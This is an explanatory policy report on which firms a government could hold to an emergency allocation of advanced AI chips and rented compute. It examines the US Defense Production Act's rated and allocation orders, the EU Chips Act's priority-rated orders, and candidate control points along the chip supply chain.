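# Who can be held to an emergency allocation of advanced AI chips and computing capacity

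## Chips, computing capacity and what it means to control them

An emergency allocation of AI chips is a government decision, backed by law, on who receives scarce advanced AI chips, or time on them, during a war, a disaster or a supply crisis. An advanced AI chip is a high-performance processor, such as Nvidia's H100 or its successors, that firms use to train and run AI models. Compute is the processing these chips deliver over time, and a firm can sell or rent it out without moving the chips.

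A government that needs grain can send trucks to the silo, but one that needs compute has to find somebody who can switch particular machines to different work and whom it can penalise for refusing. This causes much of the legal difficulty, because the firms that own, run and use the machines may be three companies in three countries.

### From the designer to the tenant

Nvidia designs its processors in California but has no factory of its own. A foundry, nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, etches the design onto silicon wafers. A memory supplier (SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron) makes the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. A packager then joins the processor and memory on a base called a substrate. TSMC does much of the packaging itself, but Nvidia has been adding other suppliers. IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* reports that Nvidia announced agreements in November 2026 with SPIL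 for packaging and with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for substrates.

A server assembler such as Foxconn or Supermicro builds the finished packages into servers and racks. A data-center owner buys the racks, or lenders set up a company, called a special-purpose vehicle, to own the chips and lease them out. A data-center operator runs the machines day to day. The tenant uses the computing capacity under a rental or service contract. It may have bought that capacity from a reseller and never dealt with the operator.

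One firm can fill several of these roles. Microsoft owns data centers, operates them and runs its own AI products in them. Other firms specialise. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, rent AI chips to model developers and other heavy users.

### New chips and chips already running

There are two supplies that a government might try to redirect, and they behave very differently.

The first is the flow of new chips. A wafer spends roughly three months in the foundry, and packaging, testing and server assembly add weeks. Officials could redirect a single truckload in an afternoon, but it would hold a tiny part of a year's output. Redirecting a large share of production to new users takes months, and those users also need a building with enough power to run the chips.

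The second is installed capacity, the chips already running in data centers. An operator can stop one job and start another with a few commands, so it can reassign these chips in hours or days if the software and network suit the new work.

In a short crisis, installed chips matter far more than new production because there are so many more of them. JPMorgan estimates AI chip shipments at 10.1 million for 2025, 16.3 million for 2026 and 23.3 million for 2027 (reported by Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). That is about 1.4 million new chips in an average month of 2026, compared with about 26 million shipped over 2025 and 2026. A government that seized every new chip for a month would therefore get about 5 percent of the two-year total. This estimate is crude because it counts weak and strong chips alike and includes some that are still waiting for power, but the correction would have to be very large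 to make new production the better source in an emergency that lasts weeks.

A government can stockpile processors, although they age in the warehouse, but it cannot store unused computing time. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, is looking for new tenants for a cluster of about 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips at around $5 per chip per hour. A cluster of that size loses 1.2 million chip-hours each day it stands idle, worth $6 million at that price. The Colossus data center in Memphis, which xAI built, used less than half of its capacity during 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, and an order issued in 2026 could not recover the rest.

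Blocks of computing capacity are also not interchangeable. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes how SpaceX ran into signal delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. SpaceX then rented the whole facility to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for $1.25 billion a month. A list of chip counts would not have shown an official that the site was more useful to a tenant who could use it as a unit than to an owner who wanted to connect it to other sites.

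### How scarce chips and compute are in late 2026

New chips are in short supply. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief and acting chief executive, told analysts on 17 November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. IT Masters Mag reports that she said Nvidia was working to get more wafers, substrates and advanced packaging, among other inputs. She also named land, power and buildings as constraints on Nvidia's customers. Two months earlier, *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia had signalled that world production of its chips and systems could fall about $100 billion short of customers' needs the following year.

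Nvidia has an interest in describing its products as scarce, but its competitors and suppliers give similar accounts. AMD's chief executive says demand is outpacing supply, Micron has already contracted more than 75 percent of its deliveries for fiscal 2027, and Coherent, which makes the optical parts that carry data between machines, has filled nearly all of its capacity for 2027. These reports come from Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*, which is careless with some of its other figures. It also reports a warning from Sam Altman of OpenAI that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from the same few AI companies. If he is right, part of the recorded demand for future years is double-counted, though he too accepts that supply currently lags demand.

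Rents for AI chips had started to fall by the end of November. SpaceX cut its asking price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15 or more per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, Parekh reports, and an index of actual rental deals showed rents for the B300, a recent Blackwell model, down 24 percent since mid-October. Parekh also writes that Anthropic will not renew its lease on the 50,000 H200s, but that may be too strong. IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力*, which covers the same research note, says only that Anthropic may not renew.

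Rents for the B200, another Blackwell model, fell about 9 percent in November but were still 48 percent higher than in late August. New chips still seem hard to get, though customers who can pay can probably find installed capacity somewhat more easily than in October. A government in a crisis would therefore be competing with paying customers for nearly everything it wanted, and would be most likely to find spare capacity in older chips.

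Military users also face a shortage of computing capacity. In spring 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called compute "a bottleneck", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. His remarks are not evidence of conditions in November, but the reasons he gave probably still applied then. The first was use in combat. During the 38-day US campaign against Iran, he said, network utilization rose fourfold and automated AI workflows consumed 894 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) a day.

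The second reason was that access widened rapidly. On 1 May the number of authorized suppliers of frontier AI models on the department's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. On 31 August officials announced that ChatGPT and Grok would join Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

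Yet 894 million tokens a day is a small load; the largest AI services process that many in minutes. Stanley also spoke of needing more capacity at every classification level, and of the security authorizations that new systems require. This suggests that the Pentagon is short of capacity authorized for classified work more than it is short of chips. If so, an order that gave the military ten thousand chips in an ordinary commercial data center might do little for the users who complained.

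### What a government can order

A priority order, called a rated order in US practice, is one that a supplier must perform before its other orders. Suppose an army buys 500 AI servers from an assembler whose customers are waiting eight months. If the contract is rated, the assembler must supply the army first, and the other customers wait longer. The government still pays for the servers under a contract.

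An allocation order reaches further, because it acts on the supply itself. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) defines allocation as control of the distribution of "materials, services or facilities" for a purpose that serves the national defense, and the inclusion of services and facilities is what makes room for rented compute. The current online text, the eCFR, has three types of allocation order:

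- A set-aside requires a firm to reserve capacity for rated orders that it has yet to receive. A cloud company might have to keep 5 percent of its chips free.
- A directive requires a firm to do something or to stop doing it, which can include diverting facilities from one purpose to another. An operator might have to suspend a tenant's training run and give the machines to hurricane forecasters.
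- An allotment fixes the maximum quantity that may go to a particular use, for instance a monthly ceiling on chip-hours for commercial image generation.

Both powers rest on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US statute. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker (2021) thought the government might use them to obtain cloud computing in a crisis, and treated allocation as an extraordinary tool for situations such as armed conflict.

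A control point is the place in the chain of making, owning and using chips where the law imposes an obligation, such as the designer or the data-center operator. An accountable party is an identifiable person or firm that can carry out an allocation order and that the government can penalise for failing to do so. Both conditions are necessary, and a firm may meet only one. For example, a leasing company in Delaware is easy to fine but may have no means of logging in to its own chips, while an operator abroad may be able to reassign every machine within hours but have no assets that the government issuing the order can reach.

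Allocation decides who gets a scarce good, while export control restricts who may have a good, whether or not it is scarce. Leaving chips unused therefore defeats an allocation but not an export ban. The two policies still affect each other. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, reported on 16 November the release of a new US rule on remote access to chips. Analysts at SemiAnalysis expect the rule to make more chips available in the United States, but the market will determine which American users get them.

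Export law is still the best evidence on how control of chips works, since few governments have tried to allocate compute, while several have spent years trying to keep chips from particular users. Their officials have had to decide whether renting out a chip counts as handing it over, how far a supplier must look into its customer's ownership, and which firm is responsible when a chip ends up somewhere prohibited. An allocation authority would face the same questions. Export law is a limited guide, however, because enforcing an allocation requires a party who can carry it out, and fewer parties can do that than can refuse to supply chips, which is all a ban requires.

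### Six elements of control

Control of AI chips has at least six parts, and different firms can hold different parts. A hall with 10,000 chips, for example, may have no single controller.

*Legal title* is ownership, which includes the right to sell the chips, pledge them to a lender and take them back when a lease ends. In the imagined hall, title belongs to a special-purpose vehicle, which may have no employees who have ever seen the machines.

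*Physical possession* means custody of the hardware. A hosting company keeps the chips in locked cages for its customers, and its technicians can unplug a server or load it onto a truck.

*Administrator access* is the power to command the machines through their software, including creating and deleting accounts, installing programs and shutting users out. The holder can be far away, such as a maintenance contractor who logs in from another country. Access can also be split, as in a bare-metal rental, where the tenant administers the operating system while the operator keeps a lower-level controller that can wipe each server or cut its power.

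*The right to schedule work* is the right to decide which job runs on which chips, and when. A research lab that rents the whole hall can run a training job overnight and serve its customers in the morning without asking anyone. Within a company, this right follows the chain of command. For example, Musk has demanded that some SpaceX engineers explain each week what they do with the company's computing resources, according to TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*.

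*A contractual claim to capacity* entitles a customer to a given amount of compute over a given period, often without identifying any particular chip. IBTimes UK, citing SpaceX's regulatory filing, reports that Google's agreement with SpaceX provides for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, subject to conditions on delivery. A customer can hold such a claim before the supplier has installed the machines. If the supplier defaults, the customer's usual remedy is money.

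*Control of power and premises* belongs to whoever can lock the building or disconnect the electricity. The hall's landlord might be a property fund, and the local utility might have a right to cut supply when the grid is under strain.

These elements give their holders different powers. The landlord, the utility and the hosting company can stop the chips from working, but that alone does not let them make the chips work for somebody else. The owner can sell the chips or decline to renew a lease, but both are slow. Only administrator access and the right to schedule work let a firm move capacity from one user to another while the machines keep running. An allocation authority therefore usually cannot rely on the owner or the landlord alone, though an export regulator often can.

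SpaceX's rentals to Anthropic and Google show how much control can depend on a single contract term. Parekh writes that either side can end the contracts on 90 days' notice. TechRadar reports that either customer can, but doesn't mention whether SpaceX can. If Parekh is right, SpaceX could take back the capacity in 90 days without breaching the contracts. If only the customers have the right, they may be able to keep the capacity into 2029, and SpaceX could put the chips to another use sooner only under a government order or through a costly breach. Even 90 days is too long in an emergency that lasts a week, when the government would have to reach whoever can log in and change the job queue.

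## How emergency supply orders work and whom they bind

A U.S. official who urgently needed a private data center to switch to different work would turn first to the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in September 1950, early in the Korean War, when the concern was supplying arms makers with steel, copper and aluminum. Title I contains the Act's powers of compulsion, and nearly everything relevant to AI chips depends on one section, 50 U.S.C. § 4511.

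### Two powers in one sentence

Subsection (a) of § 4511, which Counsel Stack's *Priority in contracts and orders* prints in full, authorizes both priority orders and allocation orders. The president can require a firm to accept a priority contract, and he can allocate materials, services and facilities in any manner and on any conditions he thinks fit. He can do either only if he judges it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.

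The priority power works through a purchase, so someone must want a specific item from a particular supplier by a set date. Allocation requires no purchase, so a set-aside or an allotment can bind a cloud company even if the government rents no computing time from it.

Congress added "services" to the allocation power in 1991. Until then the president could allocate only materials and facilities, so the government would have had to argue that redirecting rented compute meant allocating the building or the hardware.

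The president can require any person or firm to accept a contract if the president finds them capable of performing it. This power does not extend to employment contracts. An order can therefore bind CoreWeave, but it cannot force the engineers who understand CoreWeave's scheduling software to work there or stop them from resigning.

The Act defines "national defense" broadly, to include energy production, homeland security, preparation for natural disasters and the protection of critical infrastructure, as well as military programs. Hurricane forecasters would qualify for priority, but a university short of chips for its ordinary research probably would not.

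### When the president must first find that something is scarce

Subsection (b) restrains both powers only when the government uses them to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause real hardship.

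Some commentaries apply this test to every order. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the finding as a condition on any use of Title I and omits the words about general distribution. If that were right, the Defense Department would need a presidential finding for each of the roughly 300,000 rated orders it places in a typical year, most of them for ordinary parts that are not scarce.

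The history also supports the narrower reading. According to the amendment notes that Counsel Stack reproduces, Congress in 1953 kept both powers for defense production and generally ended them for the civilian market, except where defense demand was causing shortages and hardship there. That exception requires the finding. In a March 2020 order on medical supplies, Donald Trump made that finding for protective equipment and ventilators, then authorized the health secretary to control their distribution in the civilian market.

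So a single military order for 2,000 chips needs no finding, even if it severely hurts another customer's quarterly results, but a monthly ceiling on what every American cloud company may sell to image-generation firms would need one. It is less clear whether a requirement that the five largest cloud companies each hold back 5 percent of their chips would need a finding, so a cautious Commerce Department would get one signed before sending the orders.

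Subsection (b) refers to a "material" and does not mention services or facilities, so a government lawyer could argue that rationing rented chip-hours requires no finding. The wording supports this argument, but the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use, and the 2020 order treated "applicable services" as part of the market it was about to control. No court appears to have settled the point. An administration that skipped the finding would take a legal risk and save little work.

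### A rated order for 2,000 chips

The Commerce Department's regulation, 15 CFR part 700, turns the priority power into a routine that purchasing clerks can follow. A rated order needs four things:

- a priority rating with a program symbol, such as DO-A7, where A7 stands for military electronics and communications equipment
- a required delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count)
- the signature or electronic name of somebody with authority to place rated orders
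- a standard statement telling the supplier that the regulation applies

The rating has two levels. A DO order goes ahead of every unrated order, and a DX order goes ahead of DO orders as well. The Pentagon reserves DX for a short list of the most urgent programs, which the secretary or deputy secretary of defense must approve. The program symbol shows what the goods are for and does not affect the order's priority.

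Imagine an assembler in Texas that builds 100 servers a week, each with eight AI chips. A cloud company has ordered 1,200 servers, which fills the line for twelve weeks. On the first Monday, the Air Force sends a DO-A7 order for 250 servers (2,000 chips), due by the end of week 8.

The assembler has fifteen working days to accept or reject the order in writing (ten if it were rated DX). It has to accept because it sells servers of this kind. It cannot refuse because the cloud company ordered first, since the regulation does not let a supplier reject a rated order for conflicting with unrated work. It also cannot charge the Air Force more than it would charge a comparable commercial customer.

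A supplier must change its schedule only as much as the rated order's delivery date requires. The assembler can keep building for the cloud company until the middle of week 6, build the Air Force's servers for two and a half weeks, and then switch back. At the end of week 8 the cloud company has 550 servers instead of the 800 it expected.

Now suppose a DX order for another 600 servers arrives on the Tuesday, due the same date. The line can build only 800 servers by then. Of these, 600 go to the DX order and 200 go to the Air Force, whose last 50 arrive half a week late. The assembler must tell the Air Force of the delay at once.

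| Orders on the line | Air Force's 250 servers complete | Cloud company's 1,200 servers complete |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company only | n/a | end of week 12 |
| Cloud company and DO order | end of week 8 | middle of week 15 |
| Cloud company, DO order and DX order | middle of week 9 | middle of week 21 |

The assembler still needs 2,000 chips, and it must put the same DO-A7 rating on its order to Nvidia. If Nvidia can meet the delivery date only by diverting suitable chips that are in an American warehouse, packed and addressed to someone else, it must divert them. Nvidia must in turn rate its own orders for whatever it needs to fill this one, and so must every other firm that receives the rating. An obligation that began with one Air Force contract can therefore bind a maker of power supplies in Ohio that has never dealt with the military.

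The chain of rated orders does not bind suppliers outside the United States. TSMC in Taiwan may choose to help, but a DO-A7 rating does not oblige it to. A rating would bind TSMC's Arizona plant, which began making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but at the time those wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Rated orders are therefore much better at redirecting finished chips from one American customer to another than at increasing production.

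### Grounds for refusing

A supplier must reject a rated order if it cannot fill the order by the required date, or if doing so would delay rated orders of equal or higher rank that it has already accepted. In either case, it must offer the earliest delivery date it can meet.

Other grounds for refusing an order are optional. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that a firm may refuse if the buyer will not meet the firm's regularly established terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for an item the firm does not supply or a service it does not perform. The Commerce Department can direct the firm to accept the order despite either ground.

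The second of these could matter for the Pentagon's shortage of authorized capacity. A neocloud that rents chips to start-ups over the public internet can fairly say that it does not offer computing for classified work, even if it has the right chips and half of them are idle.

A firm may refuse an order for something it makes or acquires only for its own use, provided it has filled no orders for it in the previous two years. This may be the most important ground for refusing an order for compute, though it has attracted less attention than others. An AI developer that trains on its own cluster and has never rented any of it out could refuse a government order for that capacity. SpaceX could not use this ground for compute in general, since it rents out tens of thousands of chips.

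A firm that has rented out a little of its capacity must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share that it provided to others in those two years, whichever is greater. Suppose a developer rented out 8,000 of its 100,000 chips and has since doubled its fleet. On a natural reading, it would have to accept orders for up to 16,000 chips, or 8 percent of its current fleet. This gives a developer that wants to avoid rated orders a small reason never to rent out spare capacity, though an official planning for shortages would want it to.

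### When the Commerce Department allocates

An allocation order can directly cover capacity that a firm keeps for its own use, since a directive can apply even to a firm with no customers. Firms can refuse rated orders on certain grounds, but there are no equivalent grounds for refusing an allocation order. A firm that cannot comply in full must immediately tell the department how far it can comply, and must comply to that extent. If an allocation order conflicts with a rated order, the allocation order prevails.

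Under the regulation, officials may allocate only when priority ratings would not get enough of a scarce resource to defense users, or when ratings alone would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the rest of the economy. They must spread the burden fairly among suppliers and may not make any one firm give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. They must also write a plan that identifies the sources of supply, the amount to be taken from each and the likely effect on civilians. To allocate compute, someone would have to know in advance who has how many chips and how those chips are being used.

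Few precedents exist for emergency allocation. During the Korean War the government used it to divide aluminum, copper and other metals between military and civilian production. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep certain masks, respirators and gloves from leaving the country. Baker, a former military appeals judge, found little use of the power between those dates, and Rozenshtein calls the broader authorities largely untested. Nobody has established how a court would treat an order to suspend a training run.

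### Does the Act reach rented compute?

The Act very probably covers rented computing capacity. It defines services to include any effort needed for or incidental to the production or use of an industrial resource or critical technology item, and facilities to include buildings and the services that relate to their use. A cloud company that rents out chip-hours in a data center seems to fit both definitions, so it should make little difference which one the government cites.

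An order for compute looks much like an order for servers. The Department of Homeland Security might place a rated order with a neocloud for the use of 2,000 chips for 30 days to run storm forecasts. Those 1.44 million chip-hours would cost $14.4 million at $10 per chip-hour, the bottom of SpaceX's asking range for small Blackwell clusters in late November. If every suitable chip is busy, the neocloud has to interrupt an unrated tenant, because the regulation requires suppliers to divert services they are performing for unrated customers, as well as goods awaiting delivery.

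Timing is better than for hardware. An answer to an order can normally take two or three weeks, but an order for emergency preparedness can require one in as little as six hours if the disaster has already happened, or twelve if it is imminent. A willing operator could have the forecasts running the same day, while an unwilling one could spend most of a day deciding whether it had a ground for refusal.

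Executive Order 13603, which Barack Obama signed in 2012, divides the president's Title I powers among departments. Agriculture is responsible for food, Energy for energy, Health and Human Services for health resources, Transportation for civil transport, Defense for water, and Commerce for everything else, including chips and compute. Commerce lets the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, place rated orders for approved programs. The Pentagon can therefore place a rated order for 2,000 chips itself, but it would need Commerce to issue an allocation order for compute.

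A data center ordered to run storm forecasts cannot do so if the utility has cut its power, and the Energy Department is responsible for electricity. A major allocation of compute might therefore need two departments to sign compatible orders within hours of each other.

The president can redraw these boundaries quickly. On 18 March 2020 Trump gave the health secretary authority over medical supplies for the pandemic, and nine days later he gave the secretary of homeland security authority over the same supplies, as the orders in Counsel Stack's notes show. The president could do the same for compute. Two departments might then send the same operator conflicting instructions, and the operator would need to know which to follow.

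*Foreign subsidiaries* are harder to bind. The regulation applies to transactions in the United States and its territories, and American courts generally presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress has indicated otherwise. Whether an order is binding depends largely on which company receives it and where that company has to do the work.

Rated orders bind a foreign company's American subsidiary just as they bind an American company. If Nebius, whose parent company is Dutch, runs a data center in Missouri, a rated order binds the business there. An American company that accepts a rated order at home is also bound, even if it normally fills such orders from a plant in Mexico. It cannot avoid the order by calling the plant a separate supplier, because the regulation covers deliveries between parents, subsidiaries and branches.

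But the regulation, by its own terms, does not cover an order to an American cloud company's Irish subsidiary for chips in Dublin that serve European customers. The US government could pressure the parent company, which appoints the subsidiary's directors and may hold the administrator passwords. The parent might comply, but that would expose the subsidiary to claims from its European customers and perhaps to orders from the Irish government. The parent would also have a respectable legal argument for refusing.

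For military goods, the Pentagon has tried to soften this limit with security-of-supply arrangements, in which a partner government agrees to encourage its firms to give American defense orders priority. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have signed such arrangements, but Taiwan had not as of 2025. The arrangements don't give the Pentagon power to compel foreign firms, and they were designed for weapons parts, not rented processors.

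### The Act as a threat: Anthropic and Nvidia

The best-known attempt to use Title I on an AI company was a threat made on 24 February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him the government might invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Hegseth had ordered in January that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, but Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

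The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, whose supply was never in doubt. Rozenshtein therefore separates the uncontroversial power to have the Pentagon's orders filled first from the much more doubtful power to make a company sell on new terms or build something new. He then considers two demands Hegseth might have been making.

The milder demand was for the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that Claude's weights and capabilities would stay the same and only the contract terms would change. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, that it offers no one an unrestricted Claude, and that the regulation lets a firm refuse an order for a service it does not perform. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation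 language arguably favors the government. Charlie Bullock, who has also written on the Act and AI, told him that neither side was certain to win.

Requiring Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would have been the harsher demand, and it looks much more like ordering a new product. Federal agencies have claimed that the Act lets them order things a company does not ordinarily make, but Baker objected that Congress would have had to say so clearly and did not. Courts have also become less willing to find sweeping powers in vague statutes. The Supreme Court applied this principle, the major questions doctrine, when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein adds a free-speech objection, since training a model may involve expressive choices, but he considers that question unsettled.

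An order for compute would be an easier case for the government than either of these. A chip-hour is a standard product with a market price, and a neocloud that rents chips to any customer cannot plausibly say that renting them to the weather service would make them a new product. The Anthropic dispute becomes relevant when an operator's terms forbid the government's intended use, such as targeting or surveillance. The operator could then argue that its acceptable-use policy is one of its regularly established terms, and the government would have to overcome the same arguments Anthropic was preparing.

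Rozenshtein also observes that Hegseth did not need to win in court. A company may settle first if it believes that an order might come and that refusing it could be a crime. Baker made the similar but more general point that merely having a power available can be enough to get results through consultation. The threat can therefore work even where the power behind it is weak, and outsiders may never learn why a company gave way.

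A November 2026 press report claimed that officials had also considered using the Act as leverage over Nvidia, but the Pentagon denied it. Little can be concluded from the report, because it is disputed and describes officials considering the power, not issuing an order.

Under the Act, officials could place rated orders with Nvidia and put government buyers at the front of the line. With an allocation order, they could go further and decide which American customers received its next shipments. Nvidia sells nearly every chip it can get made, so each of these steps would hurt customers it wants to keep, which gives officials some leverage. But Nvidia would still be paid for the chips, and it could not hand over those it sold last year or compel TSMC to make more.

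### An expiry date of 11 December 2026

The powers in Title I are temporary, and Congress has recently renewed them for short periods. The Act reached its expiry date on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not extend it until November, when it set a new date of 30 January 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A later extension ran to 30 September 2026, which Rozenshtein and many other commentators give as the expiry date. The bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, and Trump signed it the next day, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

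The same law funds federal agencies until 11 December. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) described the deadline as still in place on 3 December. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap seemed inevitable, and the White House had suggested that it might last until 31 March. A new stopgap would probably extend the Act too, since the last one did, but it would need a clause to do so because continued funding does not change the Act's expiry date.

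After a lapse, contracts the government had already made under the Act would stand, and the sections with no expiry date would remain in force. One of these sections covers voluntary agreements, which let competing firms plan together for defense needs with protection from antitrust law. Trump used that section in June 2026, when the war with Iran had drawn down American munitions. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the official responsible wanted companies to advise together on bottlenecks. Cloud companies could share out compute in a crisis under a similar agreement, but only if they were willing.

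The armed forces also have a fallback in the Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. § 3816, which lets the president place compulsory orders for articles and materials that the forces need for their own use. Those would include servers, but the section does not mention services, so a lapse on 11 December would weaken the government's power over rented compute more than its power over hardware. Hurricane forecasters and hospitals could not use the section to obtain either hardware or rented compute.

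Congress may also narrow Title I. The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to 30 September 2031 but confine Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of August. H.R. 7688 will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Hill's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* would use the annual defense bill to extend the Act to 2031 without narrowing Title I.

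The new condition would rule out peacetime rated orders for programs that were merely important, including most of the routine orders the Pentagon places today. It would do less to restrain a president who wanted to allocate compute, because he can declare a national emergency by proclamation, and the statute governing such declarations does not define the term.

### The European Union's narrower power

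The EU's Chips Act, Regulation 2023/1781, provides for an order with almost the same name, the priority-rated order. The Act came into force in September 2023, after a chip shortage stopped production lines at European carmakers, and its drafters were thinking of missing components in cars and medical devices. The EU order differs from the American one in who can start it, whom it binds and what it covers.

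The European Commission can issue such an order only during a crisis stage activated by the Council, where the member states' governments sit. To propose activation, the Commission must have strong evidence of a semiconductor crisis, meaning that serious disruption is causing significant shortages of chips or of the things needed to make them. The shortages must also prevent the supply or repair of essential products so severely that critical sectors, such as health, energy or defense, would suffer serious harm. The Council decides by qualified majority and sets how long the stage will last.

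This test is much stricter than the one the American president has to meet. A German ministry's place as eighth in the queue for Nvidia's next chips would not satisfy it. Europe's governments did not use the crisis stage in 2025 either, when a dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia threatened carmakers with a shortage. The Dutch government had intervened under a national law of 1952.

Once the stage is active, the Commission can require some chipmakers to accept and prioritize orders for crisis-relevant products at a fair and reasonable price. This obligation overrides the chipmakers' other contracts. A firm can ask the Commission to reconsider if the firm lacks the capacity or the order would impose an unreasonable burden. The Commission can also buy on behalf of member states that ask it to.

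Only certain firms have to accept emergency orders from the European Commission. The main group is plants with the legal status of an "integrated production facility" or an "open EU foundry". Companies apply for this status, which brings faster permits and other advantages. Firms that took public money on condition that they accept such orders are also bound. Most of the companies bound by the Commission's orders therefore agreed to this beforehand. The American law binds any capable supplier in the country, including those that have never sought anything from the government.

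These powers do little to secure chips for AI. TSMC and three European partners are building a foundry in Dresden that will have to honor priority-rated orders in return for subsidy. But its owners have designed it for older manufacturing processes that suit cars and industrial machinery, and production is not due to start until 2027. The plant would be unable to make Nvidia's latest processors even if the Commission sent it a valid order for them.

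The obligation does not cover cloud operators. The Commission can prioritize only semiconductors and the intermediate products and materials that go into them, so it cannot prioritize computing time in a Frankfurt data center. A cloud operator might benefit from an order, since digital infrastructure is on the list of critical sectors, but the Commission could not use this regulation to make the operator suspend one tenant in favor of another.

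A chip company established in the EU must tell the Commission if a non-EU government, such as that of the United States, has subjected it to a priority order that significantly affects Europe's critical sectors. The Commission may then be able to impose its own order. A company with plants in both Europe and the United States could receive a DO rating for its output in Texas and a European order for the same wafers, with no agreed rule on which takes priority.

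The Commission began consulting on a revision, widely known as Chips Act 2.0, in September 2025. To apply the crisis stage to installed computing capacity, a revision would have to add computing services to the list of crisis-relevant products and extend the duty to accept orders to the firms that run data centers. Subsidizing more foundries or lowering the activation threshold would only give the Commission quicker access to chips, most of which are not made in Europe.

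## Where along the supply chain an obligation can attach

The Defense Production Act lets an official send an order to almost any capable firm in the United States, so the official has to decide which one. The government can no longer use the Act to requisition private property, including chips, because Congress let that power expire in 1953 (Schadlow 2025, *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*). Baker suggested using Title I at two points in the supply chain, chip production and access to cloud computing. An order for chips that haven't been made yet might take most of a year to produce usable compute, while an order to a cloud company could do so the same day.

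### Who has the chips

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These five are the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-center fleets. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the peak speed of an H100 counts as two.

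Orders to seven companies could cover roughly 78 percent of the world's AI compute. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch puts CoreWeave at about 852,000 and xAI, now part of SpaceX, at about 550,000. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips. Dozens of smaller cloud firms, along with laboratories and businesses that run their own clusters, had most of the rest.

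An American official could reach less than 78 percent, because the hyperscalers often build abroad. Epoch does not track which country the chips are in. Some of the chips were also not yet running, since Epoch generally counts a chip when its seller books the revenue, weeks or months before anyone can use it. Epoch does not apply a strict legal test of ownership either. It may credit a jointly owned data center to the technology company that controls it, so its figures are a better guide to who operates the chips than to who holds title.

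The largest users are a different set of firms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. Together, these estimates add up to about 30 percent of the world total. They are uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use.

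The government could get better figures than these under Section 705 of the Act, which lets it survey an industry and subpoena records. Schadlow notes that Barack Obama used the section in 2011 to get information from telecom companies. Baker found in 2021 that the Commerce Department had not published an assessment of the American AI industry since 1994. It would be worth surveying data-center operators before a crisis, because an official who doesn't know where the idle chips are will probably interrupt someone's work unnecessarily.

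### Eight control points compared

The table below compares the eight candidate control points from a US official's position. The times are rough estimates that assume a building with enough power is ready.

| Control point | Number of firms | Share of supply covered | Time from order to usable compute | Knowledge of end use | US legal reach | Harm from a mistaken order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
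| Chip designer | Five account for nearly all | Nearly all new chips, none already sold | 1–3 months from finished stock, 6 or more from new wafers | Knows large buyers, rarely their tenants | Strong, except for Huawei | Other buyers wait; next shipment can correct it |
| Foundry | TSMC dominates | Nearly all new chips outside China | 5–8 months | Knows the designer | Weak outside Arizona | Loses months of output, including chips for other industries |
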